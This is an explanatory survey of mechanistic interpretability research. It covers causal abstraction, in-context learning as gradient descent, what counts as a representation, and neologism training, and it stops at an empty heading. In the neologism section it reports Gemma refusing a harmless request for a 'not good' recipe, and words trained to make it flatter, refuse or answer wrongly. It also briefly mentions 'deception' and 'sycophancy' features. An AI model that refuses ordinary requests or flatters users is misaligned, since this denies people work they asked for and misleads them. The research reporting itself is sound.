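A rotation can find a variable only if the network stores it along directions in its activation space. The assumption that networks do this is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Causal Abstraction* states it as the claim that linear representations are enough for analysing the nonlinear components of deep learning models. If the hypothesis holds, we can read a variable from a few weighted sums, w · h, of the entries of the activation vector h, and change the variable by moving h along the corresponding directions.

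The hypothesis is plausible partly because each unit starts by computing a weighted sum, so later layers can easily use linearly represented information. Researchers have also found linear representations for many tasks, including arithmetic, factual recall and sentiment. But they usually looked only for linear representations, so these findings don't show how many nonlinear ones they missed.

At least one clear exception comes from small recurrent networks that Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as the length of the vector along that direction. If the same symbol appears twice, both occurrences lie along the same direction at very different scales, so no rotation can separate them. The board position in a model trained on the game Othello has a linear representation, though it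 first appeared to be another exception. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable nonlinearly.

Some researchers no longer require a rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes distributed alignment search with any learnable, invertible function in place of the rotation, and with a separate subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour. A more flexible function can find variables that a rotation would miss, but it can also produce a match that comes more from the function than from the network. Restricting the function to linear ones guards against this, but relies on an assumption about how networks work that may be wrong for some of them.

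### Learning from examples in a prompt

Researchers chose hierarchical equality because it has an obvious algorithm. The algorithm behind in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, is harder to identify. For example, a model given a few labeled film reviews can often label another, although its weights do not change.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that the model trains a smaller model as it processes the prompt. The smaller model exists only in the activations, and the layers improve it by gradient descent. If this is right, decades of theory about gradient descent would apply to in-context learning.

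They studied prompts that each follow a different linear rule. A prompt contains N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = Wxᵢ, then a new input x_q, and the transformer has to predict Wx_q. If we start from a guess of W = 0 and take one step of gradient descent on the average squared error, with learning rate η, the new guess and its prediction are

W = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ and ŷ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_q)

An attention layer can compute the same sum. It compares the query position with every example by a dot product and uses the results to weight what it collects from them. Ordinary attention first applies softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. *Linear attention* omits softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues chose parameters for a linear attention layer so that it compares positions by x alone and collects −y, scaled by η/N. The query position then receives −ŷ, and a final step reverses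 the sign.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and η/N is 0.1. One step of gradient descent moves W from 0 to 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1, so the prediction for the new input is 3. The attention layer computes 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6), which is also 3. It also subtracts the current predictions from the examples' y values, leaving errors of 1 and 2. A second layer can use these errors to add 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5. The prediction is then 4.5, the same as after two steps of gradient descent, and further layers bring it closer to the correct answer of 6.

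This is a how-possibly explanation. It proves that a certain kind of transformer could learn in context by gradient descent, but the researchers chose the transformer's weights themselves. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that training might never find such weights.

### What small transformers learned

Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on these prompts and compared it with their construction. The two made almost identical predictions, and their errors grew in the same way on inputs larger than any in training. The researchers also compared the weights, after correcting for the fact that multiplying one weight matrix by a number and dividing another by it leaves the layer's output unchanged. The match was close enough to see by eye, and a layer with the average of the two sets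 of weights did equally well. These results make gradient descent a how-actually explanation for this one-layer network.

The evidence is weaker for larger networks. Transformers with several layers did better than plain gradient descent, and only a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step, matched them. Matching a five-layer transformer required tuning a learning rate and a second parameter separately for every layer. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the weights no longer worked. A single layer with softmax could not match gradient descent, though two attention heads together could approximate it.

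*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a different algorithm for the same task, a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope and so needs far fewer steps. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues had found that only small models behaved like gradient descent, while larger ones behaved more like ordinary least squares, which solves for the best W directly. All these methods approach the same answer, so we may not be able to tell from the final predictions which one a network uses.

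Interchange interventions could help distinguish the algorithms, which differ in their intermediate values. In the example above, gradient descent leaves errors of 1 and 2 after the first layer. A prompt with the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) would leave errors of 1.5 and 3. If we moved those errors into the original run, the second layer should add 2.25 instead of 1.5, for a prediction of 5.25. We would have no reason to expect 5.25 from an algorithm that does not store these errors.

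### Tests in pretrained language models

A language model trained on ordinary text may work differently from small transformers trained on regression problems. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) separate the hypothesis that some set of weights makes in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task from the hypothesis that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. The construction proves a version of the first hypothesis but not the second.

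They tested the second hypothesis mainly on LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result whatever order the examples are in. But when they gave the model eight examples in ten different orders, its predictions varied considerably, and more than after fine-tuning with versions of gradient descent that can be sensitive to order. This rules out exact equivalence to whole-batch gradient descent, but not to an approximate or order-dependent version.

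They also fine-tuned the model on up to eight examples and compared its outputs with those from prompting it with the same examples. The ten most likely next words overlapped less between fine-tuning and prompting than between two prompts with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning was also less accurate in most settings. However, they fine-tuned for 200 passes through the examples, whereas the construction takes only one step per layer. They also tried updating just one weight matrix, but acknowledge that they could not search every part of the model for a hidden smaller one.

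Another of their arguments is less persuasive. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the construction's weight matrices would be zero, while the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But rotating the axes can replace many of those zeros with other numbers without changing what the network computes. Ignoring this would also have led us to conclude that the 20° network contained no variable for its first input.

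*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined a stronger claim by Damai Dai and colleagues, that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning the language model itself. Dai and colleagues had measured whether prompting and fine-tuning change the output of each attention layer in similar directions. Deutch and colleagues ran the same comparison on untrained models, which cannot learn in context. On a corrected version of the measure, where 1 means the same direction, the trained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17 on five datasets, and the untrained model scored at least as high on four of them. On a measure of attention patterns, the trained model scored higher on three of the five.

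Deutch and colleagues also found a structural reason to doubt the claim. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, but in fine-tuning the change to a layer also depends on later layers. A version of gradient descent without this dependence raised the average similarity of the attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17 across six datasets, which is still low. They note that their criticism does not apply to the regression studies, which use "gradient descent" to mean training a small implicit model.

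More recent work has not settled the matter. *Learning without training* (2025) calls implicit gradient descent a prominent hypothesis, and notes that most studies of it in standard transformers used prompts made of input-output pairs. It also cites the finding that replacing the labels in a prompt with random ones often reduces performance only slightly, which is surprising if the model is learning the task from those labels. This suggests that the examples partly serve to cue a task the model has already learned. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the proposal to classification, but its title claims only that transformers "may learn" this way.

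Three surveys are similarly cautious. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that the best possible weights for a simple one-layer transformer carry out one step of *preconditioned* gradient descent, which rescales some directions to learn faster. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the useful rescaling depends on the transformer's training data, and that the regression setting deliberately removes the meaning of language. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls the idea that each layer performs one step of gradient descent "still-debated".

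For pretrained language models, gradient descent therefore remains a how-possibly explanation. To make it a how-actually explanation, researchers would have to find the smaller model's variables in the language model's activations and show that changing them alters the predictions as gradient descent requires.

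## Describing internal states with human concepts

An interchange intervention gives the same result whether we call a variable B₁ or "the first pair is equal". In descriptions of language models, though, much of what readers understand often comes from the name. Researchers report that a model has a direction for sentiment, that it believes a statement, or that it is being deceptive. People usually act on their beliefs, and someone who deceives has some idea of the truth, so these words lead readers to expect the same of the model. Describing a network in human terms can therefore imply more than the experiment has shown.

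### Carrying information and using it

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and turns each into a test. A network's activations represent a property if they meet all three:

1. **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. A probe trained on them can then predict the property on new inputs.
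2. **Use.** The network uses this information to perform its task. If we remove it and leave the rest of the activation unchanged, the output gets worse.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about the property. If we correct them on an input where they are wrong, the output improves.

Mathematically, the first condition concerns the information that activations h carry about a property Z, which is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z before we see h and H(Z | h) is our uncertainty afterwards. A probe's average loss cannot fall below H(Z | h). If half of all reviews are favourable, H(Z) is 1 bit, so if a probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about sentiment.

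A network may not use the information that a probe can read from it. Imagine a network that sorts film reviews into horror and comedy, with two units in its last hidden layer. The first unit is +1 for horror and −1 for comedy. The second is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The network outputs "horror" whenever the first unit is positive. A probe that reads the second unit will identify sentiment perfectly. If we set that unit to zero, the probe does no better than chance, but the network still gets every genre right. The layer carries information about sentiment, but sentiment does not help to explain why the network called a review "horror". *Use and usability* (2026) likewise argues that information in the brain has no role in explaining behaviour if it never reaches the rest of the system.

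If a second output used the same layer to label sentiment, the network would be using the information, but for a different task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that a general account of representation should not depend on the task. But this dependence seems right when we are explaining a particular output, because we want to know what contributed to it.

Testing for use is harder in a real network because the same activations carry information about many properties. Harding imagines the language model BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", where it gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Suppose we remove the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT then gives both verbs the same probability. We might conclude that BERT had been using that information, but removing it may also have scrambled information about the sentence's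 grammar. Harding therefore requires that probes for all other properties give roughly the same predictions as before the removal. In practice, researchers can check only some of those properties.

Harding includes the third condition because we often want to explain a network's mistakes. For example, BERT may classify "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, moving its activations towards "noun" should make it classify the sentence as grammatical. *Representation in large language models* drops this condition, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. That may be a good reason to leave the condition out of a definition, but researchers can't use a state to predict a network's errors unless they can say what would make that state wrong.

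*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a case that comes close to meeting all three conditions. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers found a group of features that they labelled "Texas". When they suppressed these and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model was using its internal record of the state, and making that record wrong made the answer wrong in the corresponding way. The label "Texas" helps explain the answer because we can use it to choose swaps and predict their results. The explanation is partial, because the researchers also found a shortcut that leads to "Austin" without the intermediate step.

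### Beliefs and goals

Saying that a model believes Dallas is in Texas, or wants to move there, is a stronger claim than saying that it represents the concept "Texas". Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to identify propositional attitudes, which are attitudes like belief or desire towards a proposition. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, a model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters whether the model treats the proposition as a goal, a fact or a supposition.

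Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a system that would list a model's most important attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. No current method can produce such a log reliably. In one experiment, researchers trained probes on a network that played Othello to detect propositions such as "there is a black tile on e4". When they changed the activations to indicate a white tile, the network chose moves that suited a white tile. This is good evidence of something like a belief about the board. But each probe covers one proposition, and training it requires knowing when that proposition is true, which is easy in Othello but difficult in ordinary conversation. It is also not obvious how to train a probe for goals.

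Sparse autoencoders find features without a list of propositions chosen in advance, but it is often unclear what those features stand for. For example, a feature in a Claude model is active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that one can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may reflect a habit of the model rather than a thought about flattery. Similarly, a feature labeled "deception" might be active because the model is deceiving someone or because it is reading about a con artist.

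Many people deny that AI systems have beliefs because they think belief requires consciousness, understanding or a mind. Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining generalized attitudes that do not require a mind. By this definition, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. But attributing goals to a model in this sense gives us no reason to expect it to hide its goals or reconsider them, since nobody expects a thermostat to do either.

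Another objection is that belief and desire are the wrong categories. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland consider them crude even for humans, and an AI system's psychology may be quite unlike ours. Chalmers accepts that researchers may have to refine these categories, but expects something like goals and models of the world to survive. At the least, he thinks, a system should act in ways it believes will bring about what it desires, because that is part of what "belief" and "desire" mean.

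That principle makes attributions of belief testable, and one well-known test gave a mixed result. Researchers edited the language model GPT-J so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as expected if its belief had changed. A model with that belief should also complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", but the edited model did not. Chalmers concludes that the method did not reveal a robust representation of the proposition.

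One could also try to explain a system entirely by its algorithm, without attributing attitudes to it. Chalmers, a pluralist about explanation, concedes that an algorithmic account will often predict better. But he argues that it might be too complicated for people to follow, might miss generalizations, and would not tell us why the system acted. The first two points are convincing. The third assumes that the system has reasons of the kind that beliefs and desires provide, which is what the critic doubts.

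If Hilary Putnam is right, weights and activations alone cannot determine what a model's beliefs are about. He imagined a planet where a different substance looks and behaves just like water. People there would be thinking about that substance when they used the word "water", even if their internal states matched ours. Chalmers suggests including facts about the model's environment, or settling for descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here", which would be enough for most purposes.

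### The argument for new words

Chalmers would adjust human categories where they fit badly. Hewitt and colleagues, in the position paper against existing vocabulary, want to add new words. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans and machines divide the world into different concepts.
2. Existing words express human concepts, so they miss or distort many machine concepts.
3. To understand and control machines, we need to refer to their concepts concisely and combine them with the rest of our language.
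4. We therefore need new words, or neologisms.

They start from the first premise and illustrate it with move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert Go players. Their example for the second is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers found in 2017. Its activation correlated reasonably well with sentiment in a standard dataset, but probably differed from human sentiment in systematic ways. We are more likely to overlook those differences if we call what the neuron tracks "sentiment" than if we give it a new label.

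The third premise supports a weaker claim than the paper's title, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may be possible to describe any concept at length in existing words, but reply that this would be cumbersome, like describing a house every time instead of saying "house". That is a good reason to coin words, but it shows only that understanding AI without them would be slow. A new label like "sentiment-M" also guards against a false explanation, but someone would still have to work out what it means.

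### Training a word

Their method adds one token, w, to a language model's vocabulary and trains only its embedding E_w, the vector that represents w when it enters the model. Each training example consists of an ordinary prompt x containing w, a response y₊ that shows the intended concept, and a response y₋ that does not. Training minimizes the average of a loss L(x, y₊, y₋), which is lower when the model favours y₊. All the other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever w is absent.

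In the first experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600–1000 words". Google's model Gemma never met the length requirements when the researchers used the ordinary word, but often did with the new one. The researchers used a second new word to request variety, and had Gemma repeatedly guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find a given number within 40 guesses more than 99% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its average chance of success was only about 20% even after 100 guesses. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

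The first two words taught the model human concepts, but a third was meant to teach humans one of the model's. Gemma rated its own responses, and the researchers trained a word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-rated ones. When they used the word to ask for "extremely good" responses, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. Gemma answered a request for a "not good" tiramisu recipe with a refusal. This matched its ratings, which often placed refusals last, but the researchers could already see that pattern without the new word.

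In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested seven words on a small version of Gemma. They trained each word on 2,100 examples and tested it on 100 new questions. They also asked the model what each word meant, then replaced the word in the prompt with the model's answer, a check they call plug-in evaluation. The scores below measure how far each prompt moved Gemma from its usual behaviour (0%) to that of the training examples (100%). A score above 100% means Gemma went further than the examples.

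| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions often worked nearly as well as the new words, which weakens the claim that we need neologisms. But people could already name these concepts, so the test provides little evidence about concepts that people lack.

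In an earlier, informal experiment with a word for single-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack" as one of the word's synonyms. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of Gemma's responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such terms machine-only synonyms because they have the same effect on models, though people see no connection between them.

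### Does control explain?

On the interventionist view, which Geiger and colleagues adopt, the new words explain a little. For example, we can explain why Gemma gave a short answer by saying that the prompt contained the new word for short answers, and that the answer would have been longer without it. In Siegel and Craver's terms, this is an etiological explanation.

Training found an input that produces the behaviour but did not identify the internal states involved, so this is not a constitutive explanation. Nor does success show that the new word expresses a concept the model was already using. The new word, a paragraph of English and a less effective synonym all made Gemma's answers shorter, and control alone does not show which of them, if any, corresponds to a variable inside the model. Researchers could look for such a variable by checking whether the different prompts change the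 same internal state, and whether blocking that change restores the long answers.

The model's descriptions need the same caution. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as producing truncated sentences, missing words or "a random assortment of characters". That is a poor definition of a wrong answer, which can be fluent and complete. Plug-in evaluation can show that a description has the right effect, but not that it is accurate. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of both neologism papers, acknowledges that nobody has established when models can give such descriptions of what they have learned.

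### Do capable learners converge?

If all good learners arrive at the same concepts, the first premise of the argument for new words will become less true as models improve. Two hypotheses suggest they might. The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the researcher John Wentworth, holds that the structure of the world makes certain summaries useful, and that very different learners will find them. A tree, for example, is a useful unit for almost anyone who has to predict what happens in a forest. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that networks represent the world more similarly as they improve, even if some learn from text and others from images. Huh and colleagues compared which items different models placed close together. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the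 agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues answer that the gap may have narrowed as machines approached human ability but is likely to widen once they surpass it. They also expect models to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, small changes to an input that mean nothing to people but drastically alter the output. Evidence from chess supports both sides. Researchers have found states in chess engines that correlate with human concepts such as king safety. Others extracted concepts from AlphaZero that human players did not have, and successfully taught them to four top grandmasters.

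The example of "lack" also doesn't fully support either side. The word had a similar association in Gemma and Gemini, as the convergence view would predict, but not the one it has for people. Both are Google models, so they may have picked up the association from similar training rather than from any structure in the world. Agreement between networks is therefore weak evidence that they share human concepts. The comparison of recurrent networks also showed that similar geometry is poor evidence that two networks even compute in the same way.

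### Explanatory optimism

For interpretability, whether people can learn a machine's concepts may matter more than whether the machine shares ours. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes machine concepts that people lack but could learn, such as AlphaZero's chess concepts, from "alien" ones that nobody could translate into terms humans understand. The principle of explanatory optimism is a conjecture about alien concepts. Its strong form holds that people could understand everything that matters to the behaviour of an intelligent system within some class of complexity, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. The weak form holds this only for most of the important behaviour.

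Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they do not argue that the principle is true. They think interpretability depends on at least the weak form, and that a convincing case against that form should lead researchers to consider changing direction. A single alien concept vital to a system's behaviour would refute the strong form. Refuting the weak form would require showing that most of the important behaviour depends on such concepts.

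Either would be hard to show. If researchers fail to understand a network, they may just not have found the explanation yet. A refutation would need something like a proof that no person could follow any sufficiently accurate account of the network, even with help. Seiller's counting argument does not prove this, because it concerns programs in general. The principle is also too vague to refute at present, because nobody has defined the class of complexity or what counts as "most" of a system's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call for others to formalize both. Until then, the principle is better treated as a working assumption than as a finding about networks.

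### Concepts that researchers put in

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a large model is intelligible only after researchers have divided it into objects, and that the divisions come largely from the researchers. In Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, researchers substituted a more interpretable model for parts of the original, labeled the substitute's features, and grouped related ones by hand into "supernodes" such as "Texas". The danger is what the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls an inscription error, in which researchers build their own assumptions into a system and then mistake them for discoveries.

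Pafla and colleagues add that Anthropic's method gives interpretable graphs for only about 35% of prompts. The correct figure is lower, which makes the practical objection somewhat stronger. Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". The other three-quarters don't necessarily involve alien concepts, however, because the method has known limitations. It takes the model's attention patterns as given, and its stand-in model reproduces the original imperfectly.

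They also argue that people understand a system by acting on it. They imagine a clinic that gives chest-pain patients 1 point for an abnormal ECG, 1 for raised troponin (a protein that indicates heart damage) and 0.5 for being over 65, and subtracts 1 if there is a clear non-cardiac cause. Patients with at least 2 points see a cardiologist the same day. When a test shows that a patient with 1.5 points has raised troponin, a nurse can see that the total is now 2.5 and why the decision has changed. A chatbot can cite the same factors fluently, but there is no guarantee that changing one of them will have a definite effect. This is a persuasive account of what makes an explanation useful in a clinic, but research into a model's internals could still explain the model, since an explanation can be correct without being useful to a nurse.

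The inscription error is a more direct threat to such research, especially as researchers can find nameable features even in random networks. Lindsey and colleagues took the sensible precaution of choosing their labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions. If they had merely invented the "Texas" label, they would have had little reason to expect that replacing those features with "California" ones would make the model output "Sacramento". That it did is strong evidence that the features carry information about Texas that the model uses. But it does not show that "Texas" is the only or best label that would have passed the test.

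## When several incompatible descriptions fit the same network

An algorithm proposed for a network, like the label "Texas", may have rivals that would pass the same test. If two algorithms fit the network equally well but describe different internal steps, an experiment that supports either one is weaker evidence than it seems. Philosophers have argued about an extreme version of this problem since the 1980s, when some pointed out that, on a loose enough definition of running a program, every object runs every program.

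### Rocks and walls

In John Searle's example, the wall behind him would count as running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because the wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the program's steps. Hilary Putnam gave a method for constructing such matches. If a machine alternates between two states, A and B, we can match it to a rock watched for four seconds. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can call its successive states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the machine does.

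Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a machine's rules also cover what would happen in other circumstances, whereas Putnam's grouping covers only what the rock did. He added that the states of an interesting computation have parts, like the cells of a computer's memory. On his account, a system implements a computation only if each of these parts corresponds to a separate part of the system, and those parts affect one another as the computation requires. A wall is very unlikely to meet this standard for implementing a word processor. Geiger and colleagues propose causal abstraction as a way to make this idea exact.

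An old objection holds that almost any physical system can be described as running almost any algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this objection still applies to neural networks if researchers put no limits on the alignment map, the function that translates a network's activations into an algorithm's variables. It applies even though a network has well-defined parts and interchange interventions test what would have happened in other circumstances.

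### Why any algorithm can be made to fit

Their theorem concerns a network and any algorithm that solves the same task. It holds that some alignment map makes the algorithm pass every possible interchange intervention, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
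3. From every layer, each possible output can be reached by some setting of the activations.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The second and third assumptions are the strongest, and Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that each fails for some networks. But they prove that the second almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding, and cite evidence that the third usually holds for language models.

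A simplified case shows how the proof works. Suppose the algorithm has one internal variable, which we want to find in a layer with two units. We number the inputs and choose a map that translates the activations produced by input n into the code (n, n). The first number can stand for the algorithm's variable, because we can find the variable's value on input n by running the algorithm, and the second number is spare.

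An interchange from source input 7 into base input 3 replaces the first number and gives the code (7, 3). No input produces this code in an ordinary run, so we can choose which activations it translates back into. We perform the same interchange on the algorithm, note its output, and pick unused activations from which the rest of the network will produce that output. There are always enough unused activations, because we need only countably many and uncountably many are available. The full proof repeats this for each layer.

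The network then behaves exactly as the algorithm requires, but only because we worked out the algorithm's answer to every interchange and stored it in the map. Putnam's definitions of A and B also contain the sequence that the rock is supposed to compute. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting, and note that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. The theorem also does not apply to networks that fail at the task. Without an intervention, each code translates straight back into the original activations, so the map cannot correct a wrong answer.

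### Random networks that pass the test

To test whether such maps can be learned in practice, the researchers compared three kinds. The first and simplest matched variables to groups of units. The second was linear, as in the original version of distributed alignment search. The third was a small invertible neural network, which they could make more complex by adding layers or units.

The researchers first returned to hierarchical equality, the task of judging whether two pairs of objects are related in the same way. With a linear map, the algorithm that computes both equalities fitted the early layers of a trained network much better than the third layer. With a nonlinear map, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the apparent location of the computation depended on the kind of map. In networks with random weights, which cannot do the task, the most complex maps reached over 80% interchange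 intervention accuracy in the best of five runs, where chance is about 50%. An algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map, but the researchers suspect that their maps were too small for it, because the layers do seem to contain the object's identity.

The results for language models were more striking. In indirect object identification, a model has to complete a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. It picks the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. The tests used four Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models ever learn the task. Yet with a nonlinear map, the algorithm fitted randomly initialized models of all four sizes perfectly.

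They also followed the largest model through training. It began to master the task after about 3,000 steps, but a nonlinear map with eight layers fitted almost perfectly from the start. Maps with one or two layers fitted perfectly only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Training therefore seems to reduce how complex the map must be to fit well.

In the main experiments, the training and test data shared no sentences but did share names. A further experiment tested the maps on entirely different names. Even a complex map then failed on the random model, while on the trained model a nonlinear map still fitted perfectly and a linear one fitted fairly well. The maps for the random model had probably learned about particular names, while those for the trained model relied on something that carried over to new ones.

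### Restricting the maps

One remedy is to permit only simple maps, which can do less of the computing themselves. Sutter and colleagues tested this in a case where they knew the right answer. Suppose a network receives three pairs of objects, where p means that the objects in the first pair are equal, and q and r mean the same for the second and third pairs. By the distributive law of logic, "(p and q) or (q and r)" is the same as "q and (p or r)". A network can therefore reach the same result by computing "p and q" and "q and r", or by computing "q" and "p or r".

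The researchers trained one network to store p-and-q and q-and-r in its second layer. With a linear map, this algorithm fitted perfectly from that layer on, while the other scored about 0.75. When they trained a network on the other algorithm, the right algorithm again fitted better with a linear map, and the wrong one scored about 0.65. With nonlinear maps, these differences almost disappeared. Every test used freshly drawn objects, so these nonlinear maps worked on new inputs, unlike the maps for random language models. A wrong algorithm can therefore still fit well when the map is tested on held-out data.

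This is good evidence for linear maps, but the test favoured them because the training method had placed each variable in its own group of units, where a linear map could easily find it. In other networks, researchers have to choose between linear maps, which may miss a variable, and flexible ones, which may find one that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

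Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, because a complex probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has learned. They proposed various penalties for complexity but never agreed on one. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps followed the Pythia model's performance more closely than nonlinear ones did. They consider this suggestive but admit that they cannot turn it into a formal argument for linearity. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may be doing part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to choose maps case by case, and to use linear ones when they have independent reason to think the relevant features are linear.

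### Forty-five thousand accounts of one small network

Competing explanations can also arise without complex maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. They asked whether explanations in mechanistic interpretability are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation fits the evidence and meets the standards of validity.

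Their first example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler gates compute XOR. For instance, "(x or y) and not (x and y)" gives the same outputs as "(x and not y) or (y and not x)", but the intermediate values differ. When both inputs are 1, "x or y" and "x and y" in the first formula are both 1, while "x and not y" and "y and not x" in the second are both 0.

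Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations with two strategies that researchers use on larger models. In the circuit-first strategy, they looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone and then interpreted them. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign a logic gate to each neuron so that the gates agreed with the activations. The circuits had an average of about 536 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

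The algorithm-first strategy starts from a formula and searches for groups of neurons that behave like its gates under interchange interventions. The researchers counted 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement, but tried only two of them in this example. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

A hypothetical neuron shows how one circuit can have multiple interpretations. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its activation is 0 when both are 0, 0.4 when exactly one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if we count activations above 0.2 as "on", and an AND gate if we set the threshold at 0.7. Both labels fit the activations, but the neuron is better described as responding to the number of inputs that are 1. At least some of the competing interpretations may therefore arise because every neuron has to be described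 as a two-valued gate, and a richer vocabulary would replace them with a single description.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. These are undercounts, because the researchers had to skip the larger circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

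Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list all of its circuits, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid ones. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can be combined with each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209. We can't infer from this how many explanations a language model has. But, as they argue, anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to show why.

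Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out, because several were equally simple, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject a quite different one merely because it has one more node. They also consider whether we need a single explanation at all, and recall a dispute over distributed alignment search. Critics showed that patching can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. The method's defenders answered, among other things, that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the model. That is a reasonable reply if the goal is control, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which steps the network takes when nobody is intervening.

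### Two accounts of shuffling

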